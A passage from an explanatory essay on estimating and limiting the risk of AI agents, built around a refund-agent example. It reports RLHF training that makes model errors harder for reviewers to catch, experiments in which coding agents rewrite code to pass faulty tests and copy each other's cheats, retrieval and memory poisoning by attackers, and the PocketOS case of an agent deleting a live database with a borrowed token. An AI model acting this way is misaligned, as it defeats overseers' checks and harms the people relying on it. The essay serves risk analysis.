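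However, the critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human part of the experiment. The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many companies cut long texts during training and that real reviewers don't have time to read long documents either. This is a fair description of some workplaces, but their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that errors become more convincing when whoever gives the rewards can't check the answers, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in the models people buy. The critics accept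 the underlying risk and say it has already appeared in systems trained on feedback from their own users. A supplier that trained the refund agent on customers' ratings would be taking that risk, because customers rarely complain that a refund was too large.

### Why models guess

Instruction tuning can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an answer was close to the share of answers with that probability that were right, but the match was worse afterwards.

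Learning to predict text and reinforcement learning affect a model's confidence differently because they reward different things. A model that learns to predict text is penalized whenever its probabilities are too high or too low. If being less confident overall would improve its predictions, further training will make it less confident. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the answer, so it doesn't correct probabilities in this way.

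But good calibration doesn't prevent errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a well-calibrated model without further tuning should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A tuned model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

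Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when unsure because the tests used to compare them penalize declining to answer. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, even a random guess at a birthday improves the expected score, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

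Their solution is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty to match. If t is the required confidence, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with a chance q of being right can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one point, 75% needs three (the paper prints two by mistake) and 90% needs nine.

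The retailer's threshold, t, is 97.8%, because the clerk's check is worth its cost when a refund has more than a 2.2% chance of being wrong. The penalty for an error is then about 44 points. An agent that ranks first when errors aren't penalized could easily rank last with this penalty.

The mathematics shows that ordinary tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing is caused by those tests. Changing the penalty helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and on the Princeton tests, some agents' confidence was barely better than chance at indicating whether they were right.

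### Errors and refusals in newer models

Some newer models do decline more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, gives results from the GPT-5 system card for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model makes fewer errors because it declines to answer most of the questions that o4-mini would have got wrong.

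*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a harder test of factual knowledge that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. A model's score is therefore roughly the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, the top score was 54.

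The published scores and accuracies are enough to estimate how often two leading models were wrong and how often they declined to answer. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, and the Claude Fable 5.1 figures come from one it published later.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 68% |
| Score | 20 | 46 |
| Wrong (right minus score) | 37% | 22% |
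| Declined (the rest) | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 69% |

Each was the most accurate model in its ranking, but neither had the highest score. When GPT-5.5 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about six times in seven. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the later ranking with a score of 54. No model in that ranking answered more than 68% of the questions correctly, so Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most about 14% and must have declined to answer at least 18%.

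The last row of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is a poor basis for choosing a model. In another 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters. A model that knows very little can get such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. None of these figures are the error rates to expect at work, because the questions are deliberately hard and test what a model remembers, whereas a refund agent can look up an order.

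### Whether newer models reverse the 2024 findings

Newer models have partly reversed the shift from refusals to wrong answers. The best of them combine higher accuracy with fewer wrong answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini declines more than half of the questions on SimpleQA. But making models larger or more capable doesn't automatically produce this change. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model of its time on AA-Omniscience and hardly ever declined. How often a model declines seems to depend largely on how its developer trains it, so buyers have to check each model.

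Language models fail on easy questions less than they used to, but they still fail on some. After their study, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 failing at simple tasks or answering questions beyond their ability. These examples were hand-picked and came from 2024 models, so they don't show how common such failures are today. In METR's more recent results, Claude Opus 4.6 still failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes.

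The newer tests don't show whether people notice the errors, because a program or an answer key grades the answers. A model that is wrong on 22% of hard questions lets fewer errors past people than one that is wrong on 37%, unless the share that people miss rises by more than two-thirds (37/22 = 1.68). Wen and colleagues measured rises of 50–60% from training alone, in small models and under unusual conditions, so it would be rash to assume that people's ability to spot errors has stayed the same.

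Asking a second model may not help with the hardest cases. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that five current models got nearly all of its multiple-choice questions right. But on the hardest questions, models from different families often chose the same wrong answer. A doctor who asked two of them would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Some agreement is bound to be coincidence because each question has only a few options. The researchers say they can't identify the cause, but suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data.

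### Whether errors become more random

Running the same model again is another way to look for errors, but it works only if the model doesn't repeat them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose an agent handles the same complaint many times and refunds $6 too much on average, with a typical scatter of $8. Its average squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, and 64% of that comes from variance. Averaging four runs would cut the variance from 64 to 16, but the $6 average overpayment would remain however many runs were used.

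The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. The pattern also held between runs of the same question, so it can't be explained only by hard questions needing more reasoning. The longer runs were more random even though they were about as accurate.

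In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of errors that were random also fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

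Random error can fall even as its share of the total error grows. If the total falls from 100 to 20 while the random share rises from 40% to 70%, the random part falls from 40 to 14. The systematic part falls further, from 60 to 6, so rerunning the model becomes a more effective check. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the random part shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts.

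Random errors are harder for a human reviewer to deal with than systematic ones because they don't point to any type of case that needs extra care. Rerunning a job and averaging the results is also impractical for many long jobs, where the random share of errors is largest, because an agent can't safely repeat actions such as sending a payment. Systematic errors remain common. On the Princeton customer-service test, roughly half of GPT-5.5's failed runs were on tasks it failed every time.

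Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction extrapolates a long way from models that are already old. It also depends on developers rewarding the right thing, which the researchers believe was the case for their tasks. If the reward is wrong, as when a model is trained to win approval from people who can't check its answers, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve.

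### Measuring what a reviewer notices

The share of errors that reviewers catch can change with every new model, so a company has to measure it for its own reviewers. The retailer could collect 50 wrong refunds from tests of its agent, slip them into the clerk's queue as drafts, and block payment of any the clerk approves. The mistakes should come from the current agent, since those from an older model or invented by a colleague may be easier to spot. They should also be as rare as real errors, about one in 100 drafts, because a clerk who keeps finding mistakes will look harder.

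If the clerk catches 45 of the 50, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. Even the top of that range is below the 98% the retailer needs.

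## When error rate times consequence misjudges the risk

To estimate its losses, the retailer can multiply the number of refunds by the agent's error rate, the share of errors the clerk misses, and the average cost of an error. The example has used an arbitrary $50 for that cost, but real errors vary much more. They can also happen together, and some accidents involve no error that anyone would have counted.

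### When a few errors do most of the harm

Suppose 9,999 of the agent's errors in every 10,000 cost $50 each. In the remaining one, the agent enters an order number as the amount and pays a customer $2 million, which the customer spends. The average cost of an error is then

0.9999 × $50 + 0.0001 × $2,000,000 = $250

The rare error accounts for 80% of the expected harm. At 200 errors a month, the agent makes one like it about every four years, so a year's records have a 79% chance of containing none. The average cost per error is $50 in a year without one and about $883 in a year with one, so no single year's records give a figure close to the true average of $250.

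A year without a huge loss is only weak evidence that the average loss is low. If none of the year's 2,400 errors caused a huge loss, then by the rule of three, the share of errors that do could still be as high as one in 800, and the true average loss per error could be as high as $2,550.

Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when the large ones are rare but still make up much of the total. A common way to describe them is

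chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. (The limits that regulators draw on frequency-number charts have the same form, but they show how often accidents may happen, not how often they do.) If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer, and the costliest 1% of errors cause 10% of the harm. If α is 1.1, they cause 66%. If α is 1 or less, the average never settles. It keeps growing as the records get longer, until it reaches whatever limit there is on a single loss.

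Insurers have the same problem with AI. Kevin Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the insurance broker Aon that insurers have too little data on past losses to price some AI risks with confidence (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). His examples included invented answers in professional work and faults in autonomous robots.

A quick test is to delete the largest loss from the records and recalculate the average. If the average falls a lot, it is unreliable. The test won't help if every recorded loss is small, in which case the retailer has to work out the largest payment the agent could make.

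### Listing what could happen

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence and preferred "probability and consequence". Multiplying gives an average loss, which can be the same for a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one. They proposed listing every scenario that could go wrong, with its probability and damage. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst, gives a "risk curve", which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount.

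With some invented figures, the retailer's list for one year might look like this:

| Scenario | Chance | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary wrong refunds | 68% | $120,000 | 100% |
| The agent also misreads a new returns policy for a week | 10% | $300,000 | 32% |
| The agent also makes a $2 million payment | 21% | $2.1 million | 22% |
| Something nobody thought of | 1% | $5 million | 1% |

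A retailer with $1 million in the bank has a 22% chance of going bankrupt within a year, as shown in the last column. It might think it could cope if it looked only at the average loss of about $600,000, which doesn't match any of the rows.

The bottom row is Kaplan and Garrick's answer to critics of a nuclear reactor safety study, who said they worried most about accidents its analysts hadn't imagined. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added an "other" category, so that people would have to argue about its probability. They can always use the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet as evidence. Kaplan and Garrick also noted that every alternative to a reactor has unimagined accidents too, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject reactors.

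I would not trust the 1% much. Garrick later called incompleteness the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. The other percentages are uncertain too, and Kaplan and Garrick recommended drawing a family of curves to show this. If the chance of the $2 million payment could be anything from 5% to 50%, the retailer should work out what it would decide at each end.

### When errors cluster in expensive cases

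The retailer can also misjudge the risk by using the wrong average. In the formula, C is the average cost of an *error*, but companies more often know the average value of a transaction. The two are the same only if errors are equally common in cheap and expensive cases.

Suppose 99% of complaints concern $50 orders and the agent gets 0.9% of those wrong. The other 1% concern $5,000 orders, and it gets 11% of those wrong, perhaps because large orders come with unusual contracts and several deliveries. If each error costs the full value of the order:

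| | Cheap orders | Expensive orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Error rate | 0.9% | 11% | 1% |
| Value of an order | $50 | $5,000 | $99.50 |
| Expected loss per complaint | $0.45 | $5.50 | $5.95 |

In the last row, the first two columns show how much each kind of order adds to the total. Multiplying the overall error rate by the average order value gives a loss of $1 per complaint, a sixth of the true figure. Both inputs are correct, so neither would make anyone suspicious. To find the problem, the retailer has to measure error rates separately for cheap and expensive orders, using the extra complaints about expensive orders in its pre-deployment test.

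Fraud makes the link between error rate and cost much stronger, because fraudsters look for the mistakes that pay best. If an attempt costs a fraudster 10 cents and a wrong refund is worth $400, fraud is profitable when more than one attempt in 4,000 succeeds:

break-even success rate = cost of an attempt / gain from a success

An agent that resists 99.9% of attempts would therefore lose money to anyone willing to send a thousand messages. If the retailer lets it refund up to $4,000, the attacker's break-even success rate drops to one in 40,000. Higher stakes give people more reason to cause errors, so the error rate p rises with the consequence C.

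Attackers can also influence an agent without arguing with it directly. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted malicious text in material that an agent retrieves, or got it into the agent's memory just by sending queries. That text can affect what the agent does later. An error rate measured on ordinary customers is of little use for judging the risk from attackers, so the retailer should estimate how much somebody could take before anyone noticed.

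### When errors happen together

If errors tend to happen at the same time, the average harm stays the same but the worst case becomes much worse. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $400 million because of an AI agent. An insurer that covers them all expects ten claims a year, or $4 billion. If the failures are independent, it will get more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $8 billion is nearly always enough. If all the companies use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer still pays an average of $4 billion a year, but it owes nothing in most years and $400 billion in about one year in 100.

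Insurers worry about a single AI failure causing losses for many customers. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reported Kalinich's view that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not those that could affect many customers simultaneously. Buying AI from different suppliers may not remove this danger, according to research covered in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026).

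Kalinich was describing something that could happen, and an insurer has commercial reasons to narrow its cover. But whether or not the fear is justified, a company that relies on insurance for its worst losses may find that the exclusions leave those losses uncovered.

The retailer can check its own records for clusters of errors. If the agent makes an average of 200 errors a month and they are independent, the standard deviation will be about 14, and nearly every month will have between 160 and 240 errors. If the standard deviation is instead 70, dividing its square by the average gives 70²/200, or about 25, so the errors behave as if they arrived in batches of 25. The retailer should then look for what the errors in each batch have in common, such as a changed policy document or a model update. Steady monthly counts don't rule out a shared failure that hasn't happened yet, so the retailer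 also needs a list of everything that all copies of the agent depend on.

### When one agent's error causes others

Agents that read each other's work can also copy each other's mistakes, which raises the average as well as the worst case. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

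Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

A rough calculation shows how copying affects the formula's estimate. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, an average of about one will cheat, and there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If one does and 94% of the others then copy it, about 15 of the 16 will be cheating in the next round. Averaged over all teams, including those in which nobody cheats first, that makes about ten cheaters per team, compared with the one predicted by measuring the agents individually.

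Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and got this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

Some agents copied cheats even after they had been caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% for one that had already been accepted.

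Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating spread without any acceptance labels.

The effect depends heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. For gpt-5.6-terra it rose from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. The effect also didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

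Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the 94% is a poor estimate of how often refund agents would copy each other. It is still good evidence that an error rate measured on one agent may not apply to a team, so a company that plans to use a team should test a team. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

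### One error or four million

The formula also requires someone to count errors, which is harder than it sounds. One example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost a very large sum in 45 minutes in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the details.

When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, a technician missed one. That server still had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and they never retested Power Peg. The code installed on the other seven servers reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

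On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to the market until Knight shut it down. By then it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC puts the loss at over $460 million, slightly more than the $440 million Srivastava and Sah used in their calculation.

| What counts as an error | Number of errors | Loss per error |
|---|---|---|
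| A faulty installation | 1 | $460 million |
| A mishandled customer order | 212 | $2.2 million |
| An unwanted trade | 4 million | $115 |

Each row multiplies out to the same total, so any of them can describe the past, but some are worse for predicting the future. Someone who treats each trade as the unit will see a $115 problem and might check a sample of trades for mistakes. Power Peg wasn't running the day before the accident, so that check would have found nothing wrong with it.

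A sensible rule is to count errors as one if a single correction would have prevented them all. By that rule Knight had one error, and its cost depended mostly on how long it lasted:

harm = incidents × errors per minute × cost per error × minutes until someone stops it

Knight made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight could have stopped even earlier. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't automatically stop trading.

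A company has much less data when it counts incidents than when it counts trades. If Knight had previously updated its software 300 times without an accident, the rule of three would have shown only that fewer than one update in 100 leads to an accident. At $460 million per accident, the expected loss could still be as high as $4.6 million per update.

Even "one error" is a simplification. The missed server did damage only because Knight had also kept the old code, reused its signal and moved the stopping function without testing the change. Avoiding any one of these would probably have prevented the accident.

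### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen even though every component meets its specification. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs shook when they unfolded, as engineers expected, and their sensors produced a brief signal. The software followed its instructions to treat that signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still descending. More reliable legs, sensors or software would not have helped, because the problem was in how they worked together and none of them had broken.

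The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also fit this description fairly well, since the flight-control software followed its requirements, although a faulty sensor started the trouble. Pan and colleagues give an AI example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no single part of the system appears to have failed.

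The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose the courier's system marks a parcel as returned when the driver scans its label, the agent refunds every parcel marked as returned, and the warehouse opens the boxes three days later. A customer who posts an empty box gets a refund. Because the agent followed the policy, the refund would count as correct in an accuracy test, and the retailer could lose thousands of dollars this way while the agent's measured error rate stayed at zero.

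Leveson proposes starting instead from the losses a company wants to prevent and looking at every action that could lead to one. For each action, engineers ask what would happen if the system took it when it shouldn't, failed to take it when it should, took it too early or too late, or continued it for too long or not long enough. Asking about timing and duration would lead them to the refund agent's empty box, which comes from acting too early, and to Knight's server that never stops ordering.

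In principle, the formula still works if "error" includes any action that turns out badly, but nobody can measure the rate of such errors in advance without first working out what they are. A weakness of Leveson's method is that it lists dangers without estimating how likely each one is. The retailer can use that list to fill in the rows of Kaplan and Garrick's table and then estimate the probabilities separately.

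### When a loss is final

Averages are a sensible guide for someone who can survive the losses and continue. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year, but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $40 million loss. On average the company gains $200,000 a year. If it has billions in the bank, it should probably use the agent. If it has $10 million, the first such loss will bankrupt it, so it can't make up the loss with later savings. The chance of that happening within 20 years is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

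Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) makes a similar distinction for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it matters. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can train it on the new cases before the mistakes add up to much harm.

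The essay makes this precise with three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total shortfall is only ten times as high, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano notes that mathematicians can prove a bound like this for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though it is reasonable to expect one there. The bound also requires a good measure of what people want, which is the part of the problem the essay was meant to isolate.

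For someone who delegates work, the useful part is ρ × k, the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it. If the refund agent can pay at most $100 at a time and the retailer reviews its work every day, ρ × k is about $67,000 (667 refunds of $100). A retailer that can easily afford to lose that much is in a low-stakes setting and can manage the agent by its average performance. If the agent can pay out any amount, a single decision could empty the retailer's bank account, so the retailer should set a separate limit on the chance of ruin over the whole time it expects to use the agent. Keeping that chance below one in 1,000 over ten years means keeping it below about one in 10,000 each year.

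Low stakes for each decision don't guarantee safety. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. Daily reviews limit the retailer's losses only if the reviewer can tell a bad refund from a good one.

### When the formula is still good enough

The formula is still useful. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, notes that engineers often define risk as probability times consequence, which gives a figure in euros per year. Such figures are easy to add up and compare with the price of a safeguard. For frequent, small and recoverable errors, such as most wrong refunds, they are accurate enough to plan a budget.

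The formula is also better at comparing options than at predicting losses, because some of the unknowns cancel out. If two agents have the same permissions and workload, and one makes half as many errors of every kind, it will do about half the expected harm whether an error costs $50 or $250. This comparison fails if the better agent also gets more freedom, since C then differs between the options.

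It also helps to ask how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. On the original figures, having the clerk check all 20,000 refunds cost $20,000 a month and saved only $9,000, so the retailer was right to stop. With the rare $2 million error included, the average error costs $250 and checking saves $45,000 a month, if the clerk also catches nine in ten of the huge errors. Checking is worth the money once the average error costs more than about $111, which happens if one error in 33,000, or about one every 14 years, is a $2 million error. The retailer can't tell from a year of records whether its agent makes such an error that often, but it can find out today whether the payment system would let a $2 million refund through.

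## Reducing the reliability needed by limiting damage and adding checks

If the payment system refuses every refund above $5,000, the agent can't pay out $2 million by typing an order number into the amount field. The average error then costs $50 again instead of $250. A retailer that accepts losing $1,000 a month can now tolerate an error rate of 0.1%, up from 0.02%, so the limit reduces losses as much as cutting the agent's error rate by a factor of five would.

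In April 2026, a small software company learned how much damage one command can do without such limits.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident on Friday, 24 April. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

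The agent needed an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live database stored on the volume was gone, along with its backups.

According to Crane, the agent's written instructions forbade destructive commands that nobody had asked for. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the instructions didn't stop the command.

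Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails while customers arrived to collect their cars. Both companies told Leib (2026) that Railway eventually recovered everything (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

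Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access and that Railway kept backups only in the same volume as the data they were meant to protect. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though the broadest was the easiest to create, and that Railway also kept copies offsite. Each company had reason to blame the other, but they agree on the sequence of events. A limit at any of five points would have prevented or reduced the loss.

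| What happened | Limit that would have helped | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token on disk | Keep live credentials where the agent can't read them | It can't send the command |
| The token worked for the whole account | A token that can change only domains | Railway refuses the command |
| Railway asked for no confirmation | Approval by a person, outside the agent's control | Someone sees that the volume is live |
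| Railway deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay | Crane cancels the deletion |
| The backups disappeared too | A recent backup under a separate account | PocketOS restores it the same day |

None of these limits depends on how often the model makes mistakes. A model that made half as many mistakes would have been half as likely to send the command, but the command would have done the same damage.

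Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens restrict which project or environment a user can change, whereas Crane wanted to restrict which actions a token allows. A token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have allowed deletion of the live database.

### Which actions run alone, which wait and which need approval

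The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately, whereas deletions from the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface. An action can be reversible through one interface but not another, so a company should test the undo function through the interface its agent will use.

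The company can then sort actions by two things: whether someone can fully undo them in time, and the largest loss if nobody does.

- An action runs alone if someone can easily undo it or the possible loss is small.
- It waits if someone can cancel it before it takes effect and will actually look before then.
- It needs approval if it is irreversible and the possible loss is large.
- The agent gets no permission at all for an action that could ruin the company.

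We can set a threshold for "large" by dividing the cost of an approval by the chance that it catches an error. For the retailer, this gives the $111 calculated earlier.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Largest loss | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Runs alone |
| Refund $50 | Rarely | $50 | Runs alone, within a daily total |
| Close a customer's account | For 48 hours | One customer | Waits |
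| Refund $5,000 | Rarely | $5,000 | Needs approval |
| Delete the order database | Only from a separate backup | The business | No permission |

The daily total matters because an agent can pay $5,000 in a hundred refunds of $50. The retailer normally refunds about $33,000 a day, so a limit of $40,000 would rarely block legitimate refunds and would stop a runaway agent within hours.

The agent shouldn't apply these rules itself, because it can misjudge what an action will affect. If the PocketOS agent really did mistake what it was deleting for something in staging, it would have classed the deletion as harmless. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every action that affects the outside world through a separate program that the agent can't alter or switch off. As the danger increases, the program's response can go from extra logging to pausing, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating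 the whole system. Pan and colleagues also suggest describing the agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access like that of untrusted software.

### What approving the worst 1% achieves

Suppose again that 1% of complaints concern $5,000 orders, and that the agent gets 11% of those wrong, compared with 0.9% of complaints about $50 orders. The retailer has the clerk approve only the $5,000 refunds, and the clerk catches nine in ten of the errors among them.

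| Per month | No approval | Approval for the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 19,800 cheap orders | $8,910 | $8,910 |
| Loss on 200 expensive orders | $110,000 | $11,000 |
| Cost of approvals | $0 | $200 |
| Total | $118,910 | $20,110 |

Having the clerk read one refund in a hundred reduces expected harm by 83%. To achieve the same reduction without approvals, the agent would have to make about a sixth as many errors of every kind. Even if each large order took $50 of the clerk's time, approval would still be well worth the cost.

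In general, if the actions that need approval cause a share s of the harm and the approver catches a share d of the errors in them, the share of harm that remains is

1 − s × d

Here s is 92.5%, which is unusually high. If errors were equally likely in every action and equally harmful, requiring approval for 1% of actions would reduce the harm by only 0.9%. With the heavy-tailed losses described earlier, where the most harmful 1% of errors cause between 10% and 66% of the harm, it would reduce the harm by between 9% and 59%.

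The retailer also has to recognise the worst 1% before the agent acts. This is easy with refunds because the amount is visible. At Knight Capital, requiring approval for the largest trades would have missed nearly all of the damage, because the firm lost an average of only $115 on each of 4 million trades.

### Two checks and what they have in common

Two checks can be far better than one. If each misses 1% of errors, and the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

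0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Two checks with two nines each would together have four. Engineers rarely assume this, because one cause can defeat both. If the returns policy is ambiguous, for example, two reviewers may misread it in the same way. The standard correction is the beta factor, β, which is the share of each check's misses that comes from a shared cause. If each check misses a share q of errors, then

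missed by both = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure for independent checks.

Nearly all of the 0.108% comes from the first term, the shared cause, so improving the checks in other ways does little. A third check with the same shared cause would only reduce the figure to 0.100%. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the ranges for β in IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, as 0.5–5% for programmable electronics and 1–10% for equipment in the field, such as valves. Those ranges are for hardware, and the shared part appears to be much larger for software and language models.

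### Programs that fail together

The classic evidence is the 1986 experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 versions of a program often failed together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the versions from one specification without communicating. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version was very reliable on its own and had passed 200 trial inputs before the main test.

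*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 trial inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Most of the faults were in two of the fifteen conditions the programs had to check. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Using a different language or a different company's agent often didn't help.

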